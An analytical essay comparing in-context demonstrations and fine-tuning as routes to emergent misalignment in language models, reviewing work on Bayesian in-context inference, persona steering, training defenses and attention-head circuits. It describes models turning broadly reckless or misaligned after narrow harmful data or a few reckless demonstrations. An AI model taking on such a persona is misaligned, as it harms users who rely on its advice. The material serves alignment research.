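*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of why a model would form a summary. The sentences of a document usually have something in common. A biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Given a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the model can use the same kind of inference.

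Call the unknown kind of document, task or speaker the hidden cause $c$. The model's prediction is then an average over the possible causes, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})\, P(c \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Xie and colleagues proved that, for text generated by a mixture of simple random processes, this prediction becomes as accurate as possible as demonstrations accumulate. The proof requires each demonstration to provide more evidence about the cause than the unnatural jumps between demonstrations obscure. When they trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that does not depend on attention, learned from context. The theory therefore describes what a good predictor computes but does not specify which attention heads, if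 any, compute it.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly demonstrations could change a model's character. Let $c$ be "this speaker gives reckless advice." If the demonstrations $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are independent once the cause is fixed, then

$$\frac{P(c \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)}{P(\text{not } c \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(\text{not } c)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid c)}{P(d_i \mid \text{not } c)}.$$

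Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the speaker is reckless, or odds of 1 to 999. If a reckless speaker is twice as likely as any other to give each of the answers in the prompt, every demonstration doubles the odds.

| Demonstrations | Odds of a reckless speaker | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 51% |
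| 12 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 20 | 1,050 | 99.9% |

The first four demonstrations make almost no visible difference, but going from eight to twelve changes the likely answer, so an experiment that stops at four could easily miss the effect. The calculation also doesn't include the topic of the query, so the conclusion that the speaker is probably reckless applies as much to a question about boredom as to one about savings.

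But the hidden cause might be narrow. The initial 1 in 1,000 could be made up of a 9 in 10,000 probability that the speaker is reckless only about money and a 1 in 10,000 probability that the speaker is reckless about everything. Both possibilities predict reckless financial answers equally well, so financial demonstrations never change the 9-to-1 ratio between them. After 20 demonstrations, the speaker is almost certainly reckless about money, but the probability of general recklessness is only about 10%, and it would stay there after another hundred financial examples.

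The inference account can therefore predict narrow effects as well as broad ones, depending on which characters were common in the training text. If financial demonstrations affect only financial answers, that alone does not show that attention is responsible. Demonstrations on several subjects would be a better test. If each reckless answer about health or travel doubles the odds of general over purely financial recklessness, four such answers move the odds from 9 to 1 against to 16 to 9 in favor. The model should then give reckless answers to a question about boredom more often, although no demonstration concerns boredom. Relevance gating predicts little change unless the new demonstrations happen to match the query better.

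Very small networks show evidence of this kind of inference. When Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on only a few Markov chains, the networks' predictions approached those of a Bayesian calculation of which chain had produced the sequence. Identifying a known chain takes less text than estimating its transitions from scratch, but these networks failed on chains outside their training data. A summary of this kind selects from causes the model learned in training. That might not limit it much for recklessness, since ordinary text contains many reckless people.

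### Prompts and steering as changes in the odds

The odds calculation also fits the behavior of larger models. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 demonstrations of an unusual personality. Five sets of 1,000 questions covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. Each yes-or-no question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. Half of the answers that matched each personality were "yes," so always answering "yes" would have matched it only half the time.

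The researchers combined these prompts with activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. The vector was the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. Chen, Arditi and colleagues had earlier used steering to control personality traits (*Persona Vectors*, 2025).

In the model that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to the results, demonstrations and steering add to the same log odds:

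$$\log \frac{P(c \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{not } c \mid \text{prompt})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + am.$$

Here $b$ is the starting log odds, $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $m$ is the strength of the steering. The constants $\gamma$ and $a$ set how much the demonstrations and the steering contribute, and $\alpha$ makes later demonstrations count for less than earlier ones. The formula predicts an S-shaped rise as demonstrations accumulate, with steering moving the rise earlier or later. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the language model's probabilities, averaged over the five personalities.

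Discounting later demonstrations can greatly increase the number needed. In the worked example, the starting log odds are −6.9 and each demonstration adds 0.69, so without a discount the probability reaches 50% after ten demonstrations. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, it would take about 99. Steering that closed half of the initial gap would reduce the number to about 25. A character that seems unreachable with eight demonstrations might therefore need either many more of them or a modest push from another source, such as steering.

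Attention can produce a similar curve, so the close fit does not show that the model infers a hidden cause. The share of a head's attention that goes to equally well-matched demonstration tokens also follows an S-shape when plotted against the logarithm of their number. Steering shows more directly that a single internal direction can shift the behavior, but it did not work in every model the researchers tried.

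More importantly for relevance gating, the test questions had the same format as the demonstrations and concerned the same personality. Matching each question to similar demonstrations could therefore explain the demonstrations' influence as well as a general summary could. The experiment supports the claim that evidence accumulates gradually, but it did not test whether the resulting character extends to questions about other subjects.

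### A summary the model writes but does not read

The strongest reply from the gating side is that models form summaries but don't use them for every query. A summary at one position affects a later answer only if some head attends to that position, and the head might do so only when the query resembles the demonstrations in topic or format. Task-vector experiments bypass this step because the researcher inserts the summary directly. Even the dummy query in Hendel and colleagues' method suits the task, so it may help the model form a vector that an unrelated question would not produce.

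In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models demonstrations in a question-and-answer format and examined the activations on the formatting tokens, such as "Q," "A" and the colons. A simple classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated from almost any of these tokens. But when the researchers moved the activations to the same position in a prompt without demonstrations, usually only those from the colon just before the answer restored performance on the task. Activations from the other tokens had almost no effect on most tasks.

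In some cases, the summary was also usable only briefly. When a prompt called for several different operations in a row, a vector from the colon usually supported only the first. For the later ones, the model formed new representations at the commas between answers. A model may therefore have to rebuild the summary repeatedly as it writes, and each time attention could exclude demonstrations that seem irrelevant.

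These results are better evidence for gating by format than for gating by topic. A colon comes before the answer whatever the question is about, so a summary that forms there could serve questions on any subject. Li and colleagues also found that activations taken from the colon after "Q", before the query appeared, could partly restore the task when moved to the colon before the answer. Some usable information was therefore present before the model could have compared the query's topic with that of the examples. However, the tasks were mostly short and simple, and a trait such as recklessness might leave a different kind of trace. Experiments that check whether the summary changes with the query test the reply more directly.

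The financial advice experiment also suggests that format matters. The advantage of demonstrations over reference documents that Liu and colleagues found in Gemini held across four prompt templates. An attention head that responds to the layout of a demonstration could produce this pattern, but so could inference about the speaker. Reckless answers in the assistant's own turns are evidence about how the assistant behaves, while the same words in a reference document are mainly evidence about its author.

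## The case that training pressure, not attention, makes the difference

The second alternative to relevance gating is that the difference comes from how fine-tuning works and has little to do with attention. Training can often fit narrow examples most easily by changing the model's behavior in general. It also uses far more examples than a prompt usually holds. Demonstrations would therefore affect unrelated questions less than fine-tuning does, even if attention to them didn't depend on their topic.

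This explanation makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that many different weight changes would fit the narrow data, and optimization tends to arrive at one that affects behavior broadly. The second is that demonstrations act much as training does but more weakly, so their effect on distant questions is too small to notice.

### How narrow data can teach a general lesson

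Fine-tuning lowers a loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the training answers, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token. When the answers are all reckless and all about money, a model that is reckless only about money fits them as well as one that is reckless about everything, as is also true with demonstrations. Which model results depends on which is easier to reach by gradient descent, the step-by-step training procedure.

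A toy example shows how. Suppose the weights can change in two independent directions. The general direction, with strength $\alpha$, raises the score of a reckless answer to any question by 3 points per unit. The narrow direction, with strength $\beta$, raises it by 1 point per unit, and only for questions about money. On the training questions, the total rise is

$$s = 3\alpha + \beta.$$

Gradient descent changes each strength in proportion to its effect on the score, so $\alpha$ grows three times as fast as $\beta$. When the score has risen by 10 points, $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 1, and the general direction accounts for 9 of the 10 points. The score of a reckless answer to a question about boredom has also risen by 9 points, although no training example concerned boredom. The narrow direction alone could have raised the training score by 10 points, but only at a strength of 10.

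The example simply assumes that the general direction has more effect per unit. Whether this holds in real models is an empirical question.

### Narrow and general solutions compared

Soligo, Turner and colleagues addressed it in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, published in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICLR. They needed a model that had learned to misbehave in one domain only, which ordinary fine-tuning on their data did not produce. They therefore added a penalty for changes outside the domain:

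$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{narrow}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{outside}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss on the harmful examples. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's on material from other domains. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of this penalty. The penalty raises the loss if the model becomes reckless about everything, but not if it becomes reckless only about the subject of the harmful examples.

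With the penalty, the models learned the narrow behavior without the broad misalignment, so the weights can represent a narrow solution. But for parameter changes of the same size, the general solution reached a lower loss on the harmful examples. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as general misalignment requiring a smaller change to the parameters. The general solution was also more robust when the researchers perturbed it. Robustness matters because each training step uses only a small batch of examples and so moves the weights somewhat erratically, which makes a fragile solution harder to reach and keep.

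When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution did not last. Kaczér and colleagues call the defense fragile because very little unpenalized training brought the broad misalignment back. The toy example behaves the same way. The penalty holds $\alpha$ near zero, so training has to reduce the loss by changing $\beta$. Once the penalty is gone, training on any remaining loss increases $\alpha$ three times as fast as $\beta$.

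The general solution also has more influence on the model's behavior on pretraining text, according to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). This may be why it is easy to learn. During pretraining, it was useful for the model to distinguish well-meaning writers from malicious ones in general, but rarely useful to single out writers who are malicious about only one subject.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found signs of a push toward general misalignment at the very start of training. He calculated the first step that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct would take on insecure code, and on the same code paired with educational requests. The insecure-code step favored misaligned answers to unrelated questions more than the educational step did in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The difference was only about 7% of what the two steps had in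 common, and by a related measure a step on harmless chat favored misaligned answers more than the insecure-code step did. The initial push is real but small, and much of it is not specific to bad data.

To block the general solution, Nadaf then identified a few directions in the model's activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, and removed them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior, so it had not switched to a narrow solution. This could be because narrow solutions are hard to find, or because the model needs those directions to give bad advice on any subject.

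Li and colleagues question whether there is a single general solution. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, on different data sets and compared the directions associated with misalignment. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), while those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment. Training may therefore favor broad solutions, but not always the same one, and the format of the examples helps determine how broad the solution is.

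### Making the general solution more costly

If the effects of training on narrow data spread because nothing in the data counts against the general solution, adding a few examples that do count against it should limit the spread. Kaczér and colleagues tested this by mixing in an extra 5% of benign questions and answers. In one version, they chose the examples at random. In another, they left out refusals and chose answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, because a generally misaligned model should do worst on those.

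The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on bad medical advice, with one run per row.

| Training method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| With KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| With 5% random benign data | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| With 5% selected benign data | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The selected data almost eliminated the general misalignment but left the medical misalignment intact. Results were similar for legal advice, security advice and insecure code. The KL penalty was less precise here because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the harmful training examples, so it also hindered the model from learning the intended behavior from them.

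This is good evidence for the selection claim. The bad examples, the model and its attention mechanism stayed the same, but the breadth of the result changed when the loss favored distinguishing medical questions from others. Even thousands of bad examples are therefore not enough on their own to make the bad behavior spread.

### Why a prompt exerts no such pressure

When a model chooses between two answers, training pushes up the score of the answer in the data with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is that answer's current probability. If the data contains a reckless answer that the model would give 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. Once the probability reaches 90%, the push is 0.1. Training therefore pushes hardest toward answers the model is unlikely to give, and it continues until those answers become likely or the developer stops it.

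Nothing comparable happens when a model reads a prompt. The model may assign very low probability to eight reckless answers and still answer the next question carefully. No procedure computes a loss from that mismatch and repeatedly updates the model to reduce it. The model also does not search for the smallest change that would explain the examples.

A prompt can, however, reduce the pressure during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a technique in which the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leaves it out when using the model. Because the instruction already makes the trait more likely, fitting the training examples requires less change to the model, and the model shows the trait less when the instruction is absent. The instruction has this effect only if its meaning fits the trait. Kaczér and colleagues trained the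 7B Qwen model on bad medical advice. Telling the model during training that it was an "evil, malicious assistant" reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to 9.8%, while misalignment on medical questions stayed at about 52%.

Reduced pressure is one explanation. Another is that the model learned to connect the trait with the instruction, which gave it a convenient narrow solution. *Inoculation Prompting* also allows for this, and both may contribute.

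Schreiber and Goldstein mention the idea that in-context learning is itself a kind of gradient descent carried out inside the forward pass. If so, the contrast between prompts and training is less sharp. Demonstrations would also exert some pressure, but only as much as one pass through a fixed number of layers allows, so the two would differ mainly in the amount of pressure.

### The difference in dose

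Schreiber and Goldstein trained their open models on 5,400 code examples, in 43 steps of up to 128 examples each. Prompts in this research have contained between 2 and 256 demonstrations, so training used at least 21 times as many examples as any of these prompts, and 675 times as many as a prompt with eight. Some developers also train on the same examples two or three times, whereas a model processes its prompt once.

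The count is only a rough guide, because demonstrations stay available for every token of the answer. But training runs stopped early give some idea of how much a small amount of training can do. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals and looked for the last version that was no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. For DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, that version came after 8 steps, or about 1,000 examples. By then the model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task in one run and all of it in the other. Across the runs in which misalignment eventually appeared, models had learned an average of 93% of the task before it did.

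If training on a thousand insecure programs can teach a model to write insecure code without affecting its other answers, it isn't surprising that a few dozen demonstrations in a prompt don't affect them either. Training on the same few dozen might not have affected those answers, so we don't need to assume that attention filters the demonstrations out.

The number of examples needed depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on their general test, after learning only about 39% of the task on average. The test includes questions about harm and human safety, which are closer to medicine than to code. Schreiber and Goldstein see the same pattern in prompts, where Afonin and colleagues had obtained some misalignment from demonstrations of bad medical and security advice, but none from insecure code.

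The delay in the code experiments fits poorly with the simplest version of the selection claim. If general misalignment were the easiest way to fit the data, it should appear while the model is learning the task, not after the model has nearly finished learning it. Insecure code may be an exception because a model can first learn it as a coding habit. Or general misalignment may grow from the start but be too weak early on for the test to detect.

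The dose of training also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and not only on the number of examples. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on that narrow task but lost 76.5% of the broader misalignment.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar exception with risky financial advice and did not find one. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to reach a different solution. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others repeatedly raised it again. They then looked for any run that fitted the financial data at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. With 320 test questions, the largest such advantage was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. With 24 questions, there were advantages of 16 or 17 points, but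 the researchers attribute these largely to the small sample. In general, the lower the loss on the financial data, the worse the model behaved on other questions.

These results favor the view that broad misalignment is hard to avoid when the training data are all harmful advice. They cover one model and one data set, and the schedules may never have led to a different solution. They also do not contradict the GPT-4o result. Zhang and colleagues compared runs by their loss, which can keep falling after a model has mastered a task, so two models with nearly the same performance may have received very different amounts of training.

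### Comparing the methods at equal strength

The difference in dose is another reason to match prompts and training on related questions before comparing their wider effects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to do this. The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They measured how often each model gave unsafe advice in that domain and in others, such as cooking and home repair. They varied the learning rate over a very wide range, and for one model they also varied the number of examples (from 2,048 to 6,144), the number of passes through them and other settings.

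The rates followed a common pattern. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another domain. Then, approximately,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates can't move much further, which turns a curved relation into a straight line. The slope $b$ measures how quickly behavior outside the domain changes with behavior inside it.

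For illustration, take a slope of 0.6 and an intercept $a$ of −0.8.

| Unsafe answers in the training domain | Unsafe answers in the other domain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 13% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 99% | 72% |

Suppose a prompt makes a model reckless on 10% of financial questions and 6% of others, while fine-tuning makes it reckless on 90% and 49%. In both cases the rate on other questions is a little over half the rate on financial ones, and a weaker round of fine-tuning would have produced the same figures as the prompt. The gap between 6% and 49% therefore doesn't show that prompts have less reach. To show that, an experimenter would have to find a prompt that makes the model reckless on, say, 90% of financial questions and far fewer than 49% of the others.

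Mukherjee and colleagues found that a single line for each pair of domains fitted the five models well, explaining at least 90% of the variation in all ten pairs for unsafe advice. Changing the adapter's rank or the weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights, hardly altered the slope. These changes mostly moved a model along the line, reducing the spread by weakening what the model had learned. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

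One of the five models, Falcon Mamba, has no attention and instead carries information forward in a running internal state. It still followed roughly the same pattern, so the spread of a trait through training does not depend on attention. Attention may still matter for prompts, which could be tested by giving Falcon Mamba demonstrations. If they have a narrow effect in that model too, attention cannot be the reason there.

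The other domains in this study were all subjects people ask for advice about, so the slopes may not apply to questions about boredom or philosophy. Mukherjee and colleagues also did not test prompts, so using their lines to compare prompts with training is an inference.

Even a matched comparison would not distinguish relevance gating from the selection claim. If only dose matters, prompts should fall on the same line as fine-tuned models. Relevance gating and the selection claim both predict that prompts fall below it, the latter because a prompt involves no optimization that would favor a general solution. An experimenter could separate the two by artificially increasing attention to the demonstrations during unrelated questions. If relevance gating is correct, the trait should then spread to the answers to those questions.

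### Where training acts also matters

Mukherjee and colleagues did find one choice that changed the slope, which was where in the model the trained layers were. When they trained only three consecutive layers, unsafe behavior spread less if those layers were near the end of the model. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repair, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of domains.

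They also compared runs whose rates in the training domain were within 2 percentage points of each other. Across all these comparisons, training the last layers instead of the first reduced unsafe answers outside that domain by a median of only 2 points, because many runs had barely learned the behavior. When both models gave unsafe answers to at least half the questions in the training domain, the median reduction was 28 points. Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

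Mukherjee and colleagues do not know why depth matters for unsafe advice. Two models can learn the same lesson from the same data about equally well and still differ greatly in how far it generalizes, so the amount of training pressure cannot explain the difference on its own.

### The reply from relevance gating

A defender of relevance gating can accept nearly all of this. Optimization explains which weight change a model learns, but that change must still affect how the model processes a question about boredom before it can alter the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that training shifted the model's internal states for unrelated questions in much the same directions as for the training questions, especially when the two sets of states had overlapped before training. A learned change can therefore affect answers to unrelated questions without the model attending to examples, which demonstrations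 cannot do if relevance gating is right.

Training pressure explains why fine-tuning has broad effects, while relevance gating explains why demonstrations have narrow ones. If a prompt changed most of a model's answers about money but none about boredom, a low dose would not explain the difference well, since the dose was large enough to change the answers about money. The absence of optimization would not explain it either without some account of how the model distinguished the two subjects, and attention is an obvious candidate.

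A result from Li and colleagues does not really test this reply, though it seems to count against it. They put eight demonstrations of evil answers in the prompts of four models. The effect of fine-tuning on insecure code weakened consistently as questions became less like the code data, but the effect of the demonstrations did not. The demonstrations were answers to general questions unrelated to code, so distance from the code data was the wrong measure for them.

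Soligo and colleagues showed that changed weights can confine a behavior to one domain, so without something like the selection claim, relevance gating can't explain why fine-tuning so often has broad effects.

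## What attention heads take from the examples

Researchers can check two premises of relevance gating inside a model. The first is that attention to a demonstration falls as its topic gets further from the query's. The second is that the information heads read from a demonstration is specific to its topic. Most experiments on these premises use classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The answer is a single word, so researchers can see which demonstration's label a head attends to and whether that label is right for the query.

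### Three steps from examples to answer

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, traced how Llama 3 and Falcon models classify sentences. In a typical prompt, each demonstration consists of the word "sentence," a colon and a text, followed by the word "sentiment," another colon and a label. The query has the same layout but stops at the second colon, where the model must supply the label. The model gets there in three steps:

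1. While reading each text, the model builds up a summary of it at the colon just before the label. It does this for the demonstrations and for the query.
2. At each label, attention heads copy in the summary from the colon before it. The label's position then holds both the label and a description of the text it belongs to.
3. At the query's final colon, induction heads compare the query's summary with those stored at the labels. They attend to the labels whose texts resemble the query and copy them.

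In the third step, each head compares only the features that its own weight matrices extract, so a demonstration can match the query closely in one head and poorly in another.

Cho and colleagues tested the first step by checking whether texts that lie close together in the model's internal states also do so in a separate model built to represent sentence meaning. The match was best at the colon before the label. In Llama 3 70B, the match developed over roughly the first 28 of the 80 layers.

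The second step involves no selection. Heads copied a text's summary into its label just as strongly when the researchers had swapped in a wrong label. They also copied other tokens into the tokens that followed them in much the same way, so this copying seems to be a general behavior of the model that happens to be useful here.

Selection happens in the third step, but only in some heads. Cho and colleagues counted a head as an induction head if its attention from the query's colon to the demonstrations' labels was more than five times what they would get if the head attended evenly to the whole prompt. In Llama 3 70B, more than half of these heads failed the corresponding test for labels that were correct for the query. The best heads strongly favored the correct labels, but attention averaged over all heads barely favored them.

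The selective heads do roughly what relevance gating requires, at least among demonstrations of a single task. The others carry labels to the query almost at random, which pushes the answer toward the most frequent label in the prompt. If the same were true of demonstrations of financial advice, a few heads might ignore them when the question was about boredom, while many others kept attending to them.

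### Cutting the connections

An attention pattern that looks useful may still contribute nothing to the answer. Cho and colleagues therefore removed particular connections in Llama 3 8B by setting the attention weights to zero, then measured the effect on accuracy across six classification tasks. As a control, they removed the same number of connections at random. With four demonstrations and nothing removed, the model was 68.55% accurate.

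| Connection removed in every layer | Change in accuracy (points) | Random control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration texts to the colons after them | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Query text to the query's colon | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Demonstration colons to their labels | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Demonstration labels to the query's colon | −10.22 | −0.06 |

The last row concerns the step in which heads select demonstrations. Cutting this path lowers accuracy by about 10 points, while the random cuts barely lower it, so the model relies on this path. But removing the demonstrations altogether lowers accuracy by 17.90 points. The model is still almost 8 points more accurate with the path cut than without demonstrations, so some of their benefit must reach the answer in another way.

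Cho and colleagues suggest several other ways demonstrations could influence the answer. Demonstrations improve the model's summary of the query's text, which could help it choose a label even if no head copies one. The colons in later demonstrations also retrieve labels from earlier ones, and the query's colon can read the results from them. Cutting all connections between colons lowered the score by 1.56 points. Measuring only the last position's attention to the labels misses these contributions.

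In the first row, where the colons could not attend to the demonstration texts, accuracy fell to about 38%. This is well below the 50.65% the model achieved with no demonstrations and not far above the 32.50% expected from guessing. The labels were still in the prompt, but the model no longer had a sound basis for choosing among them. If heads ignored demonstrations that did not match the query, accuracy should have fallen only to about 50%.

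### When no demonstration has the right label

Cho and colleagues ran a more direct test, selecting prompts in which no demonstration had the query's correct label. For example, a positive review might follow four negative ones. A head that attends to a label only when the demonstration's text resembles the query should have little to attend to in these prompts.

The demonstrations lowered accuracy because the attention heads copied their labels, which could only mislead the model. Llama 3 8B was 33.43% accurate with the demonstrations and 50.65% without them. Cutting the path from the labels to the query's colon raised accuracy by 22.95 points, to about 56%. In Falcon 7B, the same cut raised accuracy by 29.26 points, from 27.41%.

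The path's benefit in ordinary prompts and its harm when the right label was missing came from different parts of the model. In ordinary prompts, cutting the path in the first half of Llama's layers lowered performance by 10 points, and extending the cut to the remaining layers made little further difference. When the right label was missing, cutting the path in the first three quarters of the layers raised performance by only 5.40 points, and most of the improvement came from including the last quarter. Heads in the middle of the model may thus select labels fairly well, while later heads copy whatever labels are available. An experimenter who looked for gating in only one of these regions could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

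In the same prompts, cutting the connections from the demonstration texts to their colons reduced Llama's accuracy to about 2%. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the colons then looking alike, so that heads match the query's colon to the earlier ones and copy the labels that follow. If so, a shared format is enough to make a head attend to a demonstration, even when the head has no information about its subject.

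These results are evidence against the idea that heads ignore any example that can't help. They are weaker evidence against gating by topic, because a negative film review is close in subject to a positive one. A head that gates by topic could attend to either, and the harm arises because the two reviews differ in sentiment, which determines the answer.

Cho and colleagues also give an example in which attention behaves much more as relevance gating predicts. They gave Llama 3 70B three demonstrations that paired famous people with their professions, then looked at layer 31, where induction heads were most active. For the query "Geoffrey Hinton," one demonstration had the right label, "Researcher," and the query's last token attended clearly to the labels. For "Michael Jordan," no demonstration was labeled "Athlete," and the last token attended very weakly to the labels. Most of its attention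 went to the attention sink at the start of the prompt.

This is what a closed gate should look like, but it is only one pair of queries at one layer. Both queries ask for a famous person's profession, so they are equally close to the demonstrations in topic. The heads apparently distinguished researchers from athletes, a much finer distinction than the one between finance and boredom. It is reasonable to expect heads that can make the finer distinction to make the coarser one too, but the example does not test this.

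The demonstrations also affected the answer despite receiving so little attention. Among the four professions that Cho and colleagues compared, the probability of "Athlete" rose from 0.89 without demonstrations to 1.00 with them. They call this a counterexample to their account, since the heads they had identified took almost nothing from the demonstrations. Other heads or earlier layers must have carried the influence.

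### What else induction heads supply

A larger test with names and professions gave a somewhat different result. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang and colleagues disabled the 10% of heads that behaved most like induction heads and, separately, the 10% that attended most to the previous token. On ordinary classification tasks, Llama 2 70B was 80.57% accurate with all its heads, 33.11% without the previous-token heads and 2.50% without the induction heads. Disabling an equal number of randomly chosen heads left it at 79.13%.

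The researchers then used 180 famous people in six professions and made sure that no demonstration shared the query's profession. In this test, disabling the induction heads did less damage than disabling the previous-token heads, the reverse of the usual order. This fits the idea that induction heads mainly copy labels, because the demonstrations did not include the correct label. But the model still relied on the induction heads to some extent, whereas in Cho and colleagues' test the model did better when the path from the labels was cut.

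Much of the difference probably comes from how the two groups scored answers. Cho and colleagues took the most probable of the permitted labels as the model's answer, so their scores didn't measure whether the model would say "positive" or "negative" rather than some other word. Yang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was the most probable word in the entire vocabulary. Llama 3 8B's accuracy without demonstrations was 0.3% under that rule, compared with 50.65% under the more lenient one, although the sets of tasks were not identical. If the task is to label Michael Jordan as an athlete, a demonstration labeled "singer" shows that the answer should be a profession, but not which one.

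This sort of information is more general than a label for one query. It would be useful for any name in the data set, even if the person resembled no one in the demonstrations.

### Recognizing the task and choosing the answer

Different heads provide these two kinds of information, as the research on task recognition and task learning found. Yang and colleagues, in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, identified the heads by what they write to the residual stream, not by where they attend. Each word in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the model gives a word a higher score the better its final state matches that vector. Let $u_y$ be the output vector of label $y$, let $a$ be a head's output, and let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the output vectors of all the labels. The two scores are

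$$R = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad T = \frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert},$$

where $y^*$ is the correct label. A head with a high $R$ writes strongly in directions associated with the labels, which helps the model recognize what kind of answer the task requires. A head with a high $T$ favors the correct label over the others.

In Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues disabled the top 3% of heads on each measure and averaged the results over seven data sets. Without the task-recognition heads, the proportion of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the task-learning heads, that proportion fell by only about 10 points but accuracy fell by about 30, so the model still usually gave a permitted label but chose the wrong one much more often.

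They also scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, so that a review became a meaningless string followed by "positive." The demonstrations then no longer showed which texts were positive, so disabling the task-learning heads made hardly any difference. Disabling the task-recognition heads still greatly reduced performance. These heads therefore took useful information from demonstrations that no longer resembled the query in meaning.

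The task-recognition heads tended to be the same across several data sets, while the task-learning heads varied more. Task-recognition heads also lay deeper in the model, which may be related to the late copying of labels that did so much harm in Cho and colleagues' test, though neither study establishes a connection.

Even in simple classification, some of what heads take from the demonstrations applies to every query in the task, so the premise that they read only topical content is false. But a task is still much narrower than a trait. Knowing that the permitted answers are "positive" and "negative" helps with a review of any film but not with a question about boredom. For emergent misalignment, the important question is whether heads can extract a careless attitude in the same way as a list of permitted answers, and tests with fixed labels cannot show this.

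These findings may not extend to longer answers. Yang and colleagues had the model write positive or negative film reviews, adding the combined output of one type of head to prompts without demonstrations. The output of the task-learning heads improved the reviews significantly more than that of the task-recognition heads, the opposite of the result for classification. Financial advice, like a film review, has no short list of permitted answers, so the classification result may not apply to it.

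### Whether one correction fits every query

If demonstrations produce a single summary that works for every query, adding one fixed vector to the model's activations should reproduce their effect. One vector should not be enough if attention heads take different information from the demonstrations for each query. Woo and colleagues compared these two possibilities while developing their method for replacing demonstrations with edited weights.

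They ran a model on sets of questions and answers, once with a fixed group of demonstrations and once without, and recorded how each layer's attention output changed. They then fitted the change as

$$\text{change} \approx z\,\Delta W + \Delta b,$$

where $z$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads without demonstrations, before the layer's final attention matrix. The vector $\Delta b$ is the same for every query and every token. The term $z\,\Delta W$ varies with what the model is currently processing.

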